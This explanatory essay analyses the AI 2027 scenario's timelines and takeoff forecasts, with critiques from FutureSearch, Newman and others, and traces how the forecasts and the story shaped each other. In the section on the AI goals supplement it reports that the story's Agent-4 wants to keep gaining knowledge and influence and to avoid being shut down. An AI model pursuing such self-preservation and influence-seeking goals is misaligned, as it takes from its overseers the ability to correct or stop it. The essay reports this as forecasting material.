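| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 | |

The first gap is a short version of method 1. Lifland expected an AI that saturates RE-Bench to have an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours, and the first milestone to require about 90 hours. Five doublings separate the two, which at about three months each would take 15 months. His simulation, which also allows for different growth curves, gave 18 months. Lifland and Jurkovic started from METR's trend and "intuitively" combined several adjustments to get the three-month figure, with an 80% interval from half a month to 18 months. The interval for the whole gap ran from two months to 12 years.

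For large codebases, the AI must change more than 20,000 lines of code in files that total over 500,000 lines. METR's longer tasks involved proportionally more code. Lifland treated the step as two more doublings, which would take about six months, then halved that time because nothing else about the task was getting harder at the same time.

Schwarz, the chief executive of FutureSearch, explained its disagreement in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. FutureSearch thought changes on this scale were different in kind from small ones, so a trend from small projects was a poor guide to large ones. AIs might need artificial training examples of good large changes, which would be slow to produce.

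The biggest dispute was over feedback. On RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time, and AIs did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. In a real job, there may be no score, only a vague idea of what the finished product should do.

Lifland guessed how many months of progress the AIs would lose without repeated scoring, scaled this up because real work is vaguer still, and scaled it down because the AIs would already have learned from long projects to cope with poor feedback. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine the three ranges into one of 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic looked at METR data in which AIs lagged on its messier tasks by 15 months for tasks under an hour and seven months for longer ones. He still chose a median of three months, reasoning that other progress would already have closed part of the gap and that training on easily checked tasks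 might carry over to the rest.

FutureSearch estimated that closing this gap would take 18 months. Schwarz argued that if a project takes a person six months, developers can hardly train an AI to do it in much less than six months, because people would need about that long to produce the examples or check the results. This is a strong objection if developers have to train AIs on whole projects of that length. Lifland and Jurkovic were counting on skills from shorter or easily checked tasks to carry over to such projects, and no benchmark at the time could show whether they would.

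The estimate for speed and cost had more data behind it. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a median factor of 50 a year. On RE-Bench, the cost had fallen tenfold in four months, though Lifland thought this was unusually fast. FutureSearch expected a drop closer to tenfold a year. Lifland estimated 6.9 months, but later found a mistake in his reasoning and said that without it, he would have estimated between 0.7 and 1.9 years from the same data.

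For the last gap, FutureSearch was thinking mainly of the need for many agents to divide up a project and combine their work.

FutureSearch gave the first gap, the one closest to METR's data, less time than either Lifland or Jurkovic did. Its longer total comes entirely from the other six gaps, and about two thirds of the extra time is in feedback and unforeseen problems, where the forecasters had the least evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that they had better data on time horizons and costs than on any other gap. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the whole forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

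The sums in the table slightly understate the forecasts because each distribution has a long right tail, which makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians. Lifland and Jurkovic also correlated the gaps, so when one is hard, the others tend to be hard too. This makes very long totals more common.

### How intermediate speedups shorten the wait

If research continued at its 2024 speed, Lifland's 42.5 months would run from October 2026 to the spring of 2030. But AIs would speed up the research long before any became an SC. Lifland and Jurkovic called this effect *intermediate speedups* and included it in both methods.

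The Timelines Forecast estimates that algorithmic progress will be 5% to 60% faster when AI saturates RE-Bench than it was in 2024, which gives a progress multiplier of about 1.17. Lifland expected the multiplier to reach 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrived, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40. Jurkovic expected 5.5, with an interval of 2 to 20. In the simulation, the multiplier grows exponentially from the first value to the second as AI crosses the gaps between RE-Bench saturation and a superhuman coder.

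Since the multiplier applies only to the half of AI progress that comes from algorithms, the overall speed is the average of 1 and the multiplier. With Lifland's medians, it develops like this:

| Share of the gaps crossed | Progress multiplier | Overall speed compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 1.1 |
| Half | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| All | 8.5 | 4.75 |

In total, the work takes 22 months, about half the 42.5 months it would take at the 2024 speed. Lifland's superhuman coder then arrives in the summer of 2028 instead of the spring of 2030. His simulation gave December 2028, so this estimate is close for one that uses only medians.

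The effect on the first method is about as large. If the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5, Lifland's sixteen doublings take 19 months instead of 37 on the superexponential curve, and 38 months instead of 72 at a constant doubling time. After adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased AIs, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 on the superexponential curve, or in July 2028 at a constant doubling time. Lifland's simulated median, August 2027, falls between these dates.

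The speedups therefore move the SC toward 2027 as much as the choice of curve does, and the evidence for them is weaker. Jurkovic was guessing when he estimated that AI tools had made progress in algorithms 3% to 30% faster in 2022–2024, and the multiplier of 8.5 describes a kind of AI that nobody had yet built. The calculation also follows the April 2025 code, which contained an error that made the speedups too large.

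Lifland and Jurkovic also included some slowdowns. If no superhuman coder has arrived by about 2028, the number of human researchers grows more slowly, and computing power does too from 2029, because companies can't keep increasing their spending at the same rate. Simulations that don't produce a superhuman coder in the first few years can then take decades to reach one.

### The forecasts of April 2025

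The table shows the medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1: time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no forecast |
| Method 2: benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

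Each forecaster's all-things-considered median is one to three years later than their results from the methods. Schwarz said FutureSearch moved its median from January 2032 to November 2033 because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and the leading companies might stumble or put other goals ahead of building an SC. All three forecasters thought that factors left out of the methods were more likely to delay progress than to speed it up.

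Lifland and Jurkovic concluded that 2027 was one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive in every version of the two methods. But after taking everything into account, none of the forecasters expected one by then. Jurkovic, who had the shortest timelines, gave even odds of its arriving by 2028.

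## How did the takeoff forecast get from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months?

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that human researchers with no AI help and no new chips would need more than a century to get from the superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their median estimates were 4 years to reach the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 19 more to reach the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and another 95 to reach ASI. In the scenario, AIs make the same progress between March and December 2027.

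The forecast reaches nine months by assuming that AI speeds up AI research by a factor called the progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. Kokotajlo chose some of these numbers and Lifland chose others, and they describe the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view.

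### From research years to calendar months

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the multiplier grows exponentially during each step, so each equal share of the work multiplies it by the same factor. For example, it rises from 5 at SC to 25 at SAR. Halfway through that work it is about 11, because it grows by a factor of about 2.2 in each half.

Suppose a step would take humans *H* years, and the multiplier is *a* at the start and *b* at the end. Once the AIs have done a fraction *x* of the work, the multiplier is a × (b/a)ˣ. Dividing each small piece of the work by the multiplier at that point, and adding up the pieces, gives the calendar time:

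T = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

H/a is how long the step would take if the multiplier never rose. The rest of the formula shortens that time to account for the multiplier's increase.

| Step | Human-only time (years) | Multiplier | Formula (years) | Simulated median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

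The formula overestimates the time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher because 15% of the simulations set the human-only time to zero. Including those runs lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4, which gives 0.34 years for this step.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years for the step from SAR to SIAR, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. Under the formula, the top of their human-only range, 380 years, comes to only about 6 calendar years, and their latest date for the SIAR in the same interval is 2034.

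The three simulated medians add up to 0.76 years, or nine months, which takes the story from March to December 2027. The simulation's median date for ASI is later, in April 2028, because the steps have long right tails and are correlated, as in the timelines forecast.

The height of the last multiplier has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If the multiplier stopped rising at 250, the final step would take 0.38 years instead of 0.16, a delay of less than three months. But if the multiplier stopped at 25, the remaining 114 years of human research would take more than four and a half years.

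### How long would humans need?

Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the times, and Lifland roughly extrapolated from those to the other milestones.

For the step from SC to SAR, they considered what a superhuman coder might still lack:

- It might lack nothing (15%), since people are bad at guessing which skills AIs will find hard.
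- It might need new training tasks that cost no more computing power than the old ones (25%), such as predicting the result of an experiment before it runs. Human engineers would need about two years to build these.
- It might need training tasks that cost much more computing power (30%), such as running a large research project with a team of other AIs. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would first have to find more efficient algorithms, which would take about five years.
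- It might need a scientific advance (30%), such as a way for AIs to learn from much less data. This would also take about five years.

The Takeoff Forecast guesses that the scientific advance would take years rather than decades because AI researchers had overcome many similar obstacles in the previous decade. It also argues that most obstacles serious enough to prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would have prevented a superhuman coder too.

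The 19 years from SAR to SIAR come from a calculation about accumulated research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that when an AI first matches the company's median researcher, the accumulated research will equal about ten years of work at the 2025 pace. They guess that humans alone would need five more years to reach an SAR, which would raise the total from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5.

The jump from SAR to SIAR is by definition twice as big on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, from 15 to 33.75 years. The difference is 18.75 years, which rounds to 19.

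The calculation magnifies any error in the five-year guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the guess runs from 1 to 25 years, and the same arithmetic turns 1 year into 2.3 years and 25 years into almost 400.

The takeoff forecast estimates that reaching ASI takes about 1.25 more jumps of the same size. Somewhat less than one jump takes the AI from far above the best researcher in one company to far above the best in the whole field. Another half-jump extends its lead from AI research to every cognitive task. The forecast raises the total to 1.5 to allow for changing returns to research. With median values, this gives 80 years. The forecast's simulation gave 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million, though the forecast considers the upper end probably too high.

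The forecast gives little argument for the half-jump. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique by the entrepreneur Steve Newman, one of the forecast's authors agreed that they hadn't justified it thoroughly because they "didn't get around to it". The author's basic reasons were that the skills needed for long research projects should carry over to other fields, and that an AI that learns from very little data could quickly learn whatever else it needed.

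### Does research get harder faster than the AIs get better?

The human-only times are based on the assumption that research has diminishing returns. Each doubling of the total amount of research takes twice as much work as the previous one. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much better the AIs become with each doubling.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a number called *r* to describe whether progress speeds up or slows down as AIs do more of the research. Each time the total amount of research doubles, the AIs' productivity doubles *r* times. If *r* is 1, productivity keeps pace with the total, so each doubling of research takes as long as the last. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

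The takeoff forecast calculates *r* from a guess, rather than measuring it. The guess is that humans would need five years to get from the median researcher to an SAR. Going from 10 years of research to 15 is about 0.58 doublings. The forecast puts the gain in research progress at about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an *r* of about 4. A guess of ten years instead of five would have given an *r* of 2.3.

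Tom Davidson, who built an earlier and more detailed economic model of takeoff, had a best guess of 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. Davidson mostly looked at efficiency, meaning how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match an older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this missed much of the benefit of better algorithms, because older algorithms may be incapable of some things however much computing power they get. Their analogy was that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs.

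Davidson doubled his estimate of *r* to allow for new abilities, but the takeoff forecast treats this as too small an increase. It acknowledges that such gains are harder to measure, so its higher figure rests mainly on intuition.

The choice of *r* makes an enormous difference. The table keeps the ten years of past research, the fivefold gain and the multipliers of 25 and 250, and changes only *r*:

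| *r* | Median researcher to SAR, humans only | SAR to SIAR, humans only | SAR to SIAR, calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 years | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 | 12 years | 89 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.2 | 28 years | 520 years | 8 years |

With Davidson's later figure, this step alone would take until the mid-2030s. Progress could still be very fast for a while. Davidson gave a 50% chance that fully automated AI research would fit three years of normal AI progress into one.

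### Where the multipliers come from

The SC's multiplier of 5 comes from a list of ways to get more research out of the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would go about 100 times faster, so that it took almost no time compared with waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. They then estimated how much a company could gain by reorganising its work around nearly instant coding:

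- It could put all its chips on the most important project for a while, since they would no longer sit idle while the team wrote code (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- It could choose projects that need smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop failed experiments early (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).
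- It might lose some speed because copies of the same AI have the same blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).

Together these give a multiplier of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it to 5 and called it "just a guess".

Extending the list to a superhuman AI researcher gave a multiplier of 417. The Takeoff Forecast rejected this figure because it felt too high, and acknowledged that it was also a reason to suspect that the superhuman coder's multiplier was too high. It relied instead on two survey-based methods for the superhuman AI researcher.

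One method starts by imagining that everyone in the company works 30 times faster. The number of chips stays the same, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would reduce their speed to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8.)

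The takeoff forecast then multiplied by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the company's best. It roughly halved the result because the AIs would be less diverse than a human team. This gave 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

The 2.5 comes from another small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the authors asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, while the authors had expected 4. Because real companies already employ some of the best researchers, the authors assumed that an SAR would bring only half of the 6.25-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, which is its square root, 2.5.

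The other method uses interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked how fast AI would progress if each person at the company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered all AI progress, while their multiplier covers only software. They then multiplied the result by the same 2.5 to get 24.

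The takeoff forecast calls the close agreement between the two methods surprising and settles on 25. But the methods aren't independent, since both include the 2.5 from the survey of eight friends. Without it, each method gives about 10, and those results are based on two small groups of people and several guesses. The five interviewees also gave separate estimates for individual improvements, such as better debugging and smaller experiments. Multiplied together, these came to 14, nearly three times their direct answers. Lists of separate speedups seem to give high totals, and the SC's multiplier comes from such a list.

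The later multipliers depend even more on the eight friends. Their median estimate was that *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, accounted for a 3.25-fold difference between a company of median researchers and a company of the best. An SIAR is two such gaps above an SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the SAR's 25 by 10 to get 250. Another 1.25 of these tenfold jumps would have given ASI a multiplier of about 4,400, but they lowered it to 2,000 because they expected diminishing returns.

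These figures assume that the differences between good and excellent human researchers continue far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw no sign of a limit among the best researchers and thought that research taste alone could improve at least a thousandfold. But they compared their extrapolation to a caveman walking into the sea until it is too deep to stand, then wondering how deep it is miles from shore.

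### Can AI research really go that much faster?

One common objection comes from *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing which says that if part of a process can't go any faster, speeding up the rest has a limited effect. For example, if a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, research can become at most ten times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI can also make each experiment more valuable. If AIs chose experiments that taught researchers three times as much, progress could triple even if every experiment took just as long.

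In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman argued that this reply was too simple. AI research also involves tasks such as collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs, and brilliance at one can't always make up for slowness at another. Programmers often run into Amdahl's law when they try to make a system just twice as fast, and a multiplier of 2,000 would require AI to speed up almost everything.

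Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, answered in the comments that the SAR's definition already deals with this. An SAR does all of a researcher's job 30 times faster, so no part is left at human speed. The computing power available for experiments could still hold it back.

Newman agreed that he had misunderstood the milestone. He disagreed instead about how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, because he thought the tasks that are hardest to automate would delay the second milestone. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he wrote that he still had trouble accepting such high multipliers but that his intuition might be wrong.

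Greenblatt's answer is convincing for multipliers of 25 and above, but Newman still has a good objection to the earlier part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow four years of human research for AIs to master everything in the job besides coding. If some of those skills turn out to be much harder than others, the multiplier will stay closer to 5 than to 25 until the AIs master the hardest one.

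The objection about computing power is harder to answer. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson called it one of the strongest objections to a software-driven takeoff, although he didn't ultimately find it convincing. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that *r* is probably close to or below 1 once experiments and data are taken into account. They expected a software-driven takeoff to stall before algorithms became ten times more efficient.

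Kokotajlo and Lifland had already allowed for limited experiments, but mainly through their adjustment to the Slack poll. One of the six respondents said that having a tenth of the compute would cut their speed to 20% of normal. If the calculation used 20% instead of 40%, making everyone 30 times faster would speed up research by a factor of less than 3 instead of 7, and the SAR's multiplier would be about 10.

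Their main reply is that better researchers need less computing power to learn the same amount. They point to the survey of eight friends and to the very high salaries that AI companies pay their best people. AI models have also kept improving for a fixed amount of computing power, and AI research is unlikely to be near its physical limits by the time AIs can do all of it. Greenblatt found a similar argument plausible. He estimated that the best employees use compute about ten times as effectively as the median ones, so an AI two such gaps above the best employees might use it a hundred times as effectively as they do.

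The salaries are good evidence that some researchers are worth much more than others, but weaker evidence of how much thousands of excellent researchers could accomplish while sharing the same chips. Companies pay these salaries for the limited talent they can hire, and their supply of chips is growing at the same time.

Other forecasters expected a slower takeoff, mainly because they expected lower multipliers. Three forecasters from FutureSearch thought humans alone would need 11.5 years to get from SAR to SIAR, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but expected the step to take one calendar year instead of 0.3. Their medians imply an average multiplier of about 12, compared with about 64 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Greenblatt also thought the human-only times were somewhat too long and the multipliers too high, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

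### The forecast's dates and the story's

| Milestone | Forecast median | 80% interval | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | none | March 2027 |
| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting the forecast after they had fixed the story's dates, which they considered nearly as plausible as their medians. The dates are close to the medians because the story is near the middle of a very wide distribution. The simulation gives at least a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives more than 70 years after the superhuman coder, so the method doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff.

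The takeoff forecast gives a multiplier for each milestone, while Dean's compute forecast gives multipliers of 4, 10, 50 and 2,000 for the four quarters of 2027. Dean describes these as quarterly averages, but they make more sense as values for the end of each quarter. An average of 2,000 over the last quarter would be far too high, since the SIAR, with a multiplier of 250, arrives only in November. As end-of-quarter values, Dean's figures match the story's multipliers of 4 in March, 10 in June and 50 in September, and the takeoff forecast's 2,000 for the ASI that arrives in December. The only real difference is then the SC's multiplier, which is 4 in the story and 5 in the takeoff forecast.

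These dates all assume an SC in March 2027. The calculation for the SIAR shows why a later SC would also mean a slower takeoff. Suppose that matching the median researcher takes 20 years of accumulated research instead of 10, and *r* stays the same. Humans would then need ten more years instead of five to reach an SAR, and 37.5 years instead of 19 to get from there to an SIAR.

Growth in computing power was one of two things Kokotajlo and Lifland said they had left out for lack of time. They held computing power fixed, which probably makes the forecast too slow. By Dean's figures, the leading company's experiments get about five times as much compute in the last quarter of 2027 as in the first.

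The takeoff forecast also leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers. Every simulation uses exactly 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, even though the forecast's survey-based estimate for the SAR ranged from 8 to 139. Halving all four multipliers would double the calendar time of every step, turning nine months into a year and a half. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the published intervals, especially for the SAR, whose interval covers only a year.

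The model that replaced this one in December 2025 allows computing power to grow. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from full coding automation to superintelligence was now about two years.

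## Did the forecasts produce the story, or the story the forecasts?

The takeoff forecast starts from the story's date for the superhuman coder, and the later parts of the compute forecast assume the AIs described in the story, so the forecasts can't all have come before the story. The authors say they worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months and edited each to fit the other. How much a supplement affected the story depended mostly on how early it was ready and how much rewriting its results would have required.

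### The year came before the model

Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that he wrote the first draft of the scenario in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of 2024, and they spent about nine more months on it. Dean worked part-time on the compute and security forecasts and helped write the matching parts of the story. Near the end, Lifland focused on the timelines and takeoff forecasts while Larsen did much of the drafting.

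The story already reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do essentially all human work, in 2027, because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time. As Lifland remembers it, Kokotajlo thought that AIs were very good at most things except long tasks that require many steps and noticing and correcting mistakes. Companies had done little training on such tasks, so a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. Kokotajlo also couldn't find a benchmark whose trend suggested that AIs would max it out only after 2027.

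The published timelines model can't have been the source of the 2027 date. Its first method extends METR's time horizon trend, which METR published in 2025, about a year after the first draft. The second method, which starts from a benchmark and adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps, is a more plausible source, since Kokotajlo recalled using a "very crude, handwavy version" of it when he settled on 2027.

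The finished model affected what the authors believed. Together with other new evidence, it moved Kokotajlo's median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 and Lifland's from the mid-2030s to about 2031. By then the authors had built the story around 2027, and they decided not to spend the time to move everything a year later.

### An argument about what the models were for

Much of this history came out in the comments on Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (2025). Oliver Habryka, who helped build the AI 2027 website, commented that the scenario had been through more intense review than any other big writing project he had seen. Someone asked him whether the reviewers had noticed the problems with the timelines model.

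Habryka didn't know, and he thought the question gave the model too much importance. He saw most of the supplements as essays that helped explain the intuitions behind the story, and he wondered whether the project would have been better off without them. He compared the timelines forecast to a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post, done to check that an idea isn't completely crazy. He doubted that more than a few people involved had got their beliefs from its curve-fitting. He argued that people who forecast something this complicated rely on a mental model that covers far more cases than a formal one could.

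A critic replied that most readers would be surprised to learn that the supplements hadn't generated the story in any meaningful sense. Most of the people the critic had talked to outside AI research were "extremely surprised" to hear this, and the critic thought the authors should state it explicitly.

Kokotajlo said the critic's version was false. He and Lifland reconstructed the history as well as they could remember it, and Kokotajlo concluded that Habryka's description was "somewhat accurate" but undersold the supplements. Early versions of the supplements had influenced the story, some of them strongly, but the authors hadn't finished the supplements first and then written a story from the results, as many readers supposed they had.

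Habryka said he wasn't speaking for the team, but that if its members disagreed with him, he thought they were confused about where their own beliefs came from. That claim is hard to disprove from memory, but the change in Lifland's median is some evidence against it. Lifland said his timelines got shorter after he worked on the model. However, METR's data appeared during the same period and might have changed his mind without any simulation.

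Readers had good reason to think that the models came first. In a box in the story, AI Futures Project explains the later milestones by writing "Here are our forecasts" and listing the dates on which the story reaches them. It then describes the method of the takeoff forecast, which makes it look as if the method produced the dates. Another box has a graph of rising time horizons, which the authors presented as the output of a simplified timelines model. In December 2025 they replaced the curve because they had made a mistake in generating the original.

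The supplements claim less. Lifland and Jurkovic say only that 2027 is one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive in all their model-based forecasts, and that one arrives that year in the story. Alexander's description of the scenario as "research-backed" fits this if it means that the authors had published arguments for their claims, but would be misleading if it meant that they had calculated the story's events.

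Lifland estimated that the timelines model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario, which the authors considered much more valuable. Hundreds of people reviewed the scenario. The authors sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the scenario's later drafts, but Lifland thought that almost none of them had looked at it. The authors asked a few people, most notably the FutureSearch forecasters, to review the timelines forecast specifically, but they mainly wanted estimates of the numbers that go into the model. They didn't specifically ask whether the model itself made sense.

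### What each supplement contributed

Dean's compute forecast has the most direct connection to the story. Kokotajlo said that the first version dates from early 2024 and that the authors put results from it and later versions straight into the scenario. Lifland told AXRP this was easy because changing the number of chips a company owns rarely changes the plot.

Agent-1's training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations and China's 12% share of the world's AI chips are the same in the scenario and the compute forecast. The forecast also contributed to the definition of a superhuman coder, which requires the company to run copies of the coder on 5% of its compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5% because the forecast had the company using roughly that share for AI researchers at that point. They also calculated from the forecast that 5% of 10 million H100-equivalents would run about 200,000 copies, the number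 of Agent-3 copies in the story.

Other figures don't match. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 in the story and $45 billion in Dean's forecast. The world's AI data centres draw 38 gigawatts in the story and 29 in the forecast. The company's compute costs, however, are $40 billion in both. The authors may have updated some numbers in one document and forgotten to change them in the other.

The later parts of the forecast depend on the story, so the chip supply is the part that came into the story from outside.

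**AI goals.** Kokotajlo said that early versions of this supplement were "basically responsible" for what the AIs in the story ultimately want. The authors gave these AIs *instrumentally convergent* goals, which help with almost any other goal, such as gaining knowledge and influence. In the story, Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, keep growing in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down.

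Lifland remembers that the authors didn't know what goals such an AI would have, so they listed hypotheses. The list grew into the supplement, and the hypothesis that seemed most likely went into the story, though he thought they had given it only a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The story follows this forecast closely, but according to the forecast, it is probably wrong about the AI's goals.

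Kokotajlo placed the security forecast somewhere between a sanity check and a direct source. It didn't lead to any large changes, but it confirmed that China would probably be able to steal a model, as it does in the scenario in February 2027, and it helped the authors decide what to write about cyberattacks.

The authors used two takeoff models. For the first version of the story, which they called the practice scenario and mostly threw away, they used a simplified version of Tom Davidson's economic model. Their own later work determined which milestones the story focuses on and the progress multiplier for each. This is why the story distinguishes a superhuman coder from a superhuman AI researcher, and why research goes 25 times faster when the superhuman AI researcher arrives.

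The authors are less sure whether the forecast also set the story's pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought in 2025 that an early, crude version might have changed the pace significantly, but they couldn't remember. A year later, Lifland told AXRP that the forecast had informed the spacing of the milestones. Otherwise, he said, it and the timelines forecast mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Making the takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant rewriting much of the story, so the authors made few changes.

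A footnote to the takeoff forecast explains why some of its dates differ from the story's. Kokotajlo and Lifland "locked in the progression in the scenario" and then kept adjusting their forecasts, so their median for superintelligence ended up four months later than the story's date. This may also be why the project's research page gives 2028 as the story's year for superintelligence.

Late changes could also explain why the superhuman coder's multiplier is slightly higher in the forecast than in the story, though the footnote doesn't mention multipliers.

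The story also supplied some of the forecast's assumptions, including the starting date of March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland used OpenBrain, the story's fictional company, to define the progress multiplier. To find any company's multiplier, they compare its progress with what it could achieve without AI if it had OpenBrain's projected staff and computing power. They did this because a company's multiplier would otherwise jump if it fired most of its researchers, even though its AI hadn't improved.

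**Timelines.** According to Kokotajlo, the authors mostly used the final timelines model as a sanity check, and would have rewritten the story if the model's results had led them to think 2027 was no longer plausible. When they published the scenario, they offered at least $250, on AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, to anyone who changed their minds about an important forecast so much that they would have written a substantially different scenario.

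This test was easy to pass because the model's range of dates is so wide that 2027 could be plausible even if the median were several years later. FutureSearch's overall median was 2033, yet it still gave about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by some point in 2027.

The test wasn't very independent either. Lifland and Jurkovic chose most of the model's inputs by judgement, so the model mainly tested whether their guesses about the separate steps added up to a date near the one in the story. That is still worth checking, because people's guesses about the parts of a problem often don't fit their guess about the whole. FutureSearch's forecasters provided a more independent test by choosing their own numbers, but they used Lifland and Jurkovic's list of gaps.

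### The parts with no forecast behind them

None of the supplements predicts how governments will react to advances in AI. The authors relied for that on their own judgement, feedback and tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the arrival of AGI. The exercise described on the project's website begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model. The authors start there because they think it is the last point in the story that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They expect major governments to consider extreme measures after that point.

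The exercises can show what people might do in this situation, but they can't test whether it will arise in 2027, because the players start in it. The results also vary a lot. Most games end with superintelligence, but in some, governments hand power to the leading company without noticing, and a few escalate to a world war.

The authors wrote the racing ending by asking what seemed most plausible at each step. For the slowdown ending, they first decided that humans would stay in control, then looked for the most likely way to get there from the same starting point. Lifland said they tried for a while to write a version in which humanity had more than a few months to make its AIs safe, but couldn't make the international politics realistic.

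The table sorts the main parts of the story by their connection to the forecasts. "Imported" means the authors carried a result or assumption from one document into the other. "Shaped" means a forecast influenced what they wrote, and "checked" means they compared the story with a forecast and left the story unchanged. "Independent" means no supplement covers that part.

| Part of the story | Forecast | Direction of influence | Tie |
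|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips and size of training runs | Compute | Forecast to story | Imported |
| OpenBrain's use of its chips in 2027 | Compute | Both ways | Shaped |
| Agent-4's goals | AI goals | Forecast to story | Imported |
| China's theft of Agent-2 | Security | Forecast confirmed the story | Checked |
| Cyberattacks | Security | Forecast to story | Shaped |
| Choice of milestones and their multipliers | Takeoff | Forecast to story | Shaped |
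| Time between milestones | Takeoff | Forecast to story, to an uncertain extent | Checked, and probably shaped by early versions |
| March 2027 as the start of the takeoff | Takeoff | Story to forecast | Imported |
| Superhuman coder in 2027 | Timelines | Early judgement to story; later model confirmed it as plausible | Checked |
| Government reactions and the two endings | None | None | Independent |

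## Why is the story set in 2027 if its authors' medians were later?

The story is set in 2027 because that had been Kokotajlo's median for AGI since December 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. He attributed the change mostly to the timelines forecast's second method, but suspected that the method convinced him because other events, such as a slowdown in the gains from pre-training, had already changed his intuitions.

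Lifland later reconstructed how both forecasters' AGI timelines had changed in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The entries for 2018 and 2020 are rough because Lifland inferred them from forecasts of slightly different things.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
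|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
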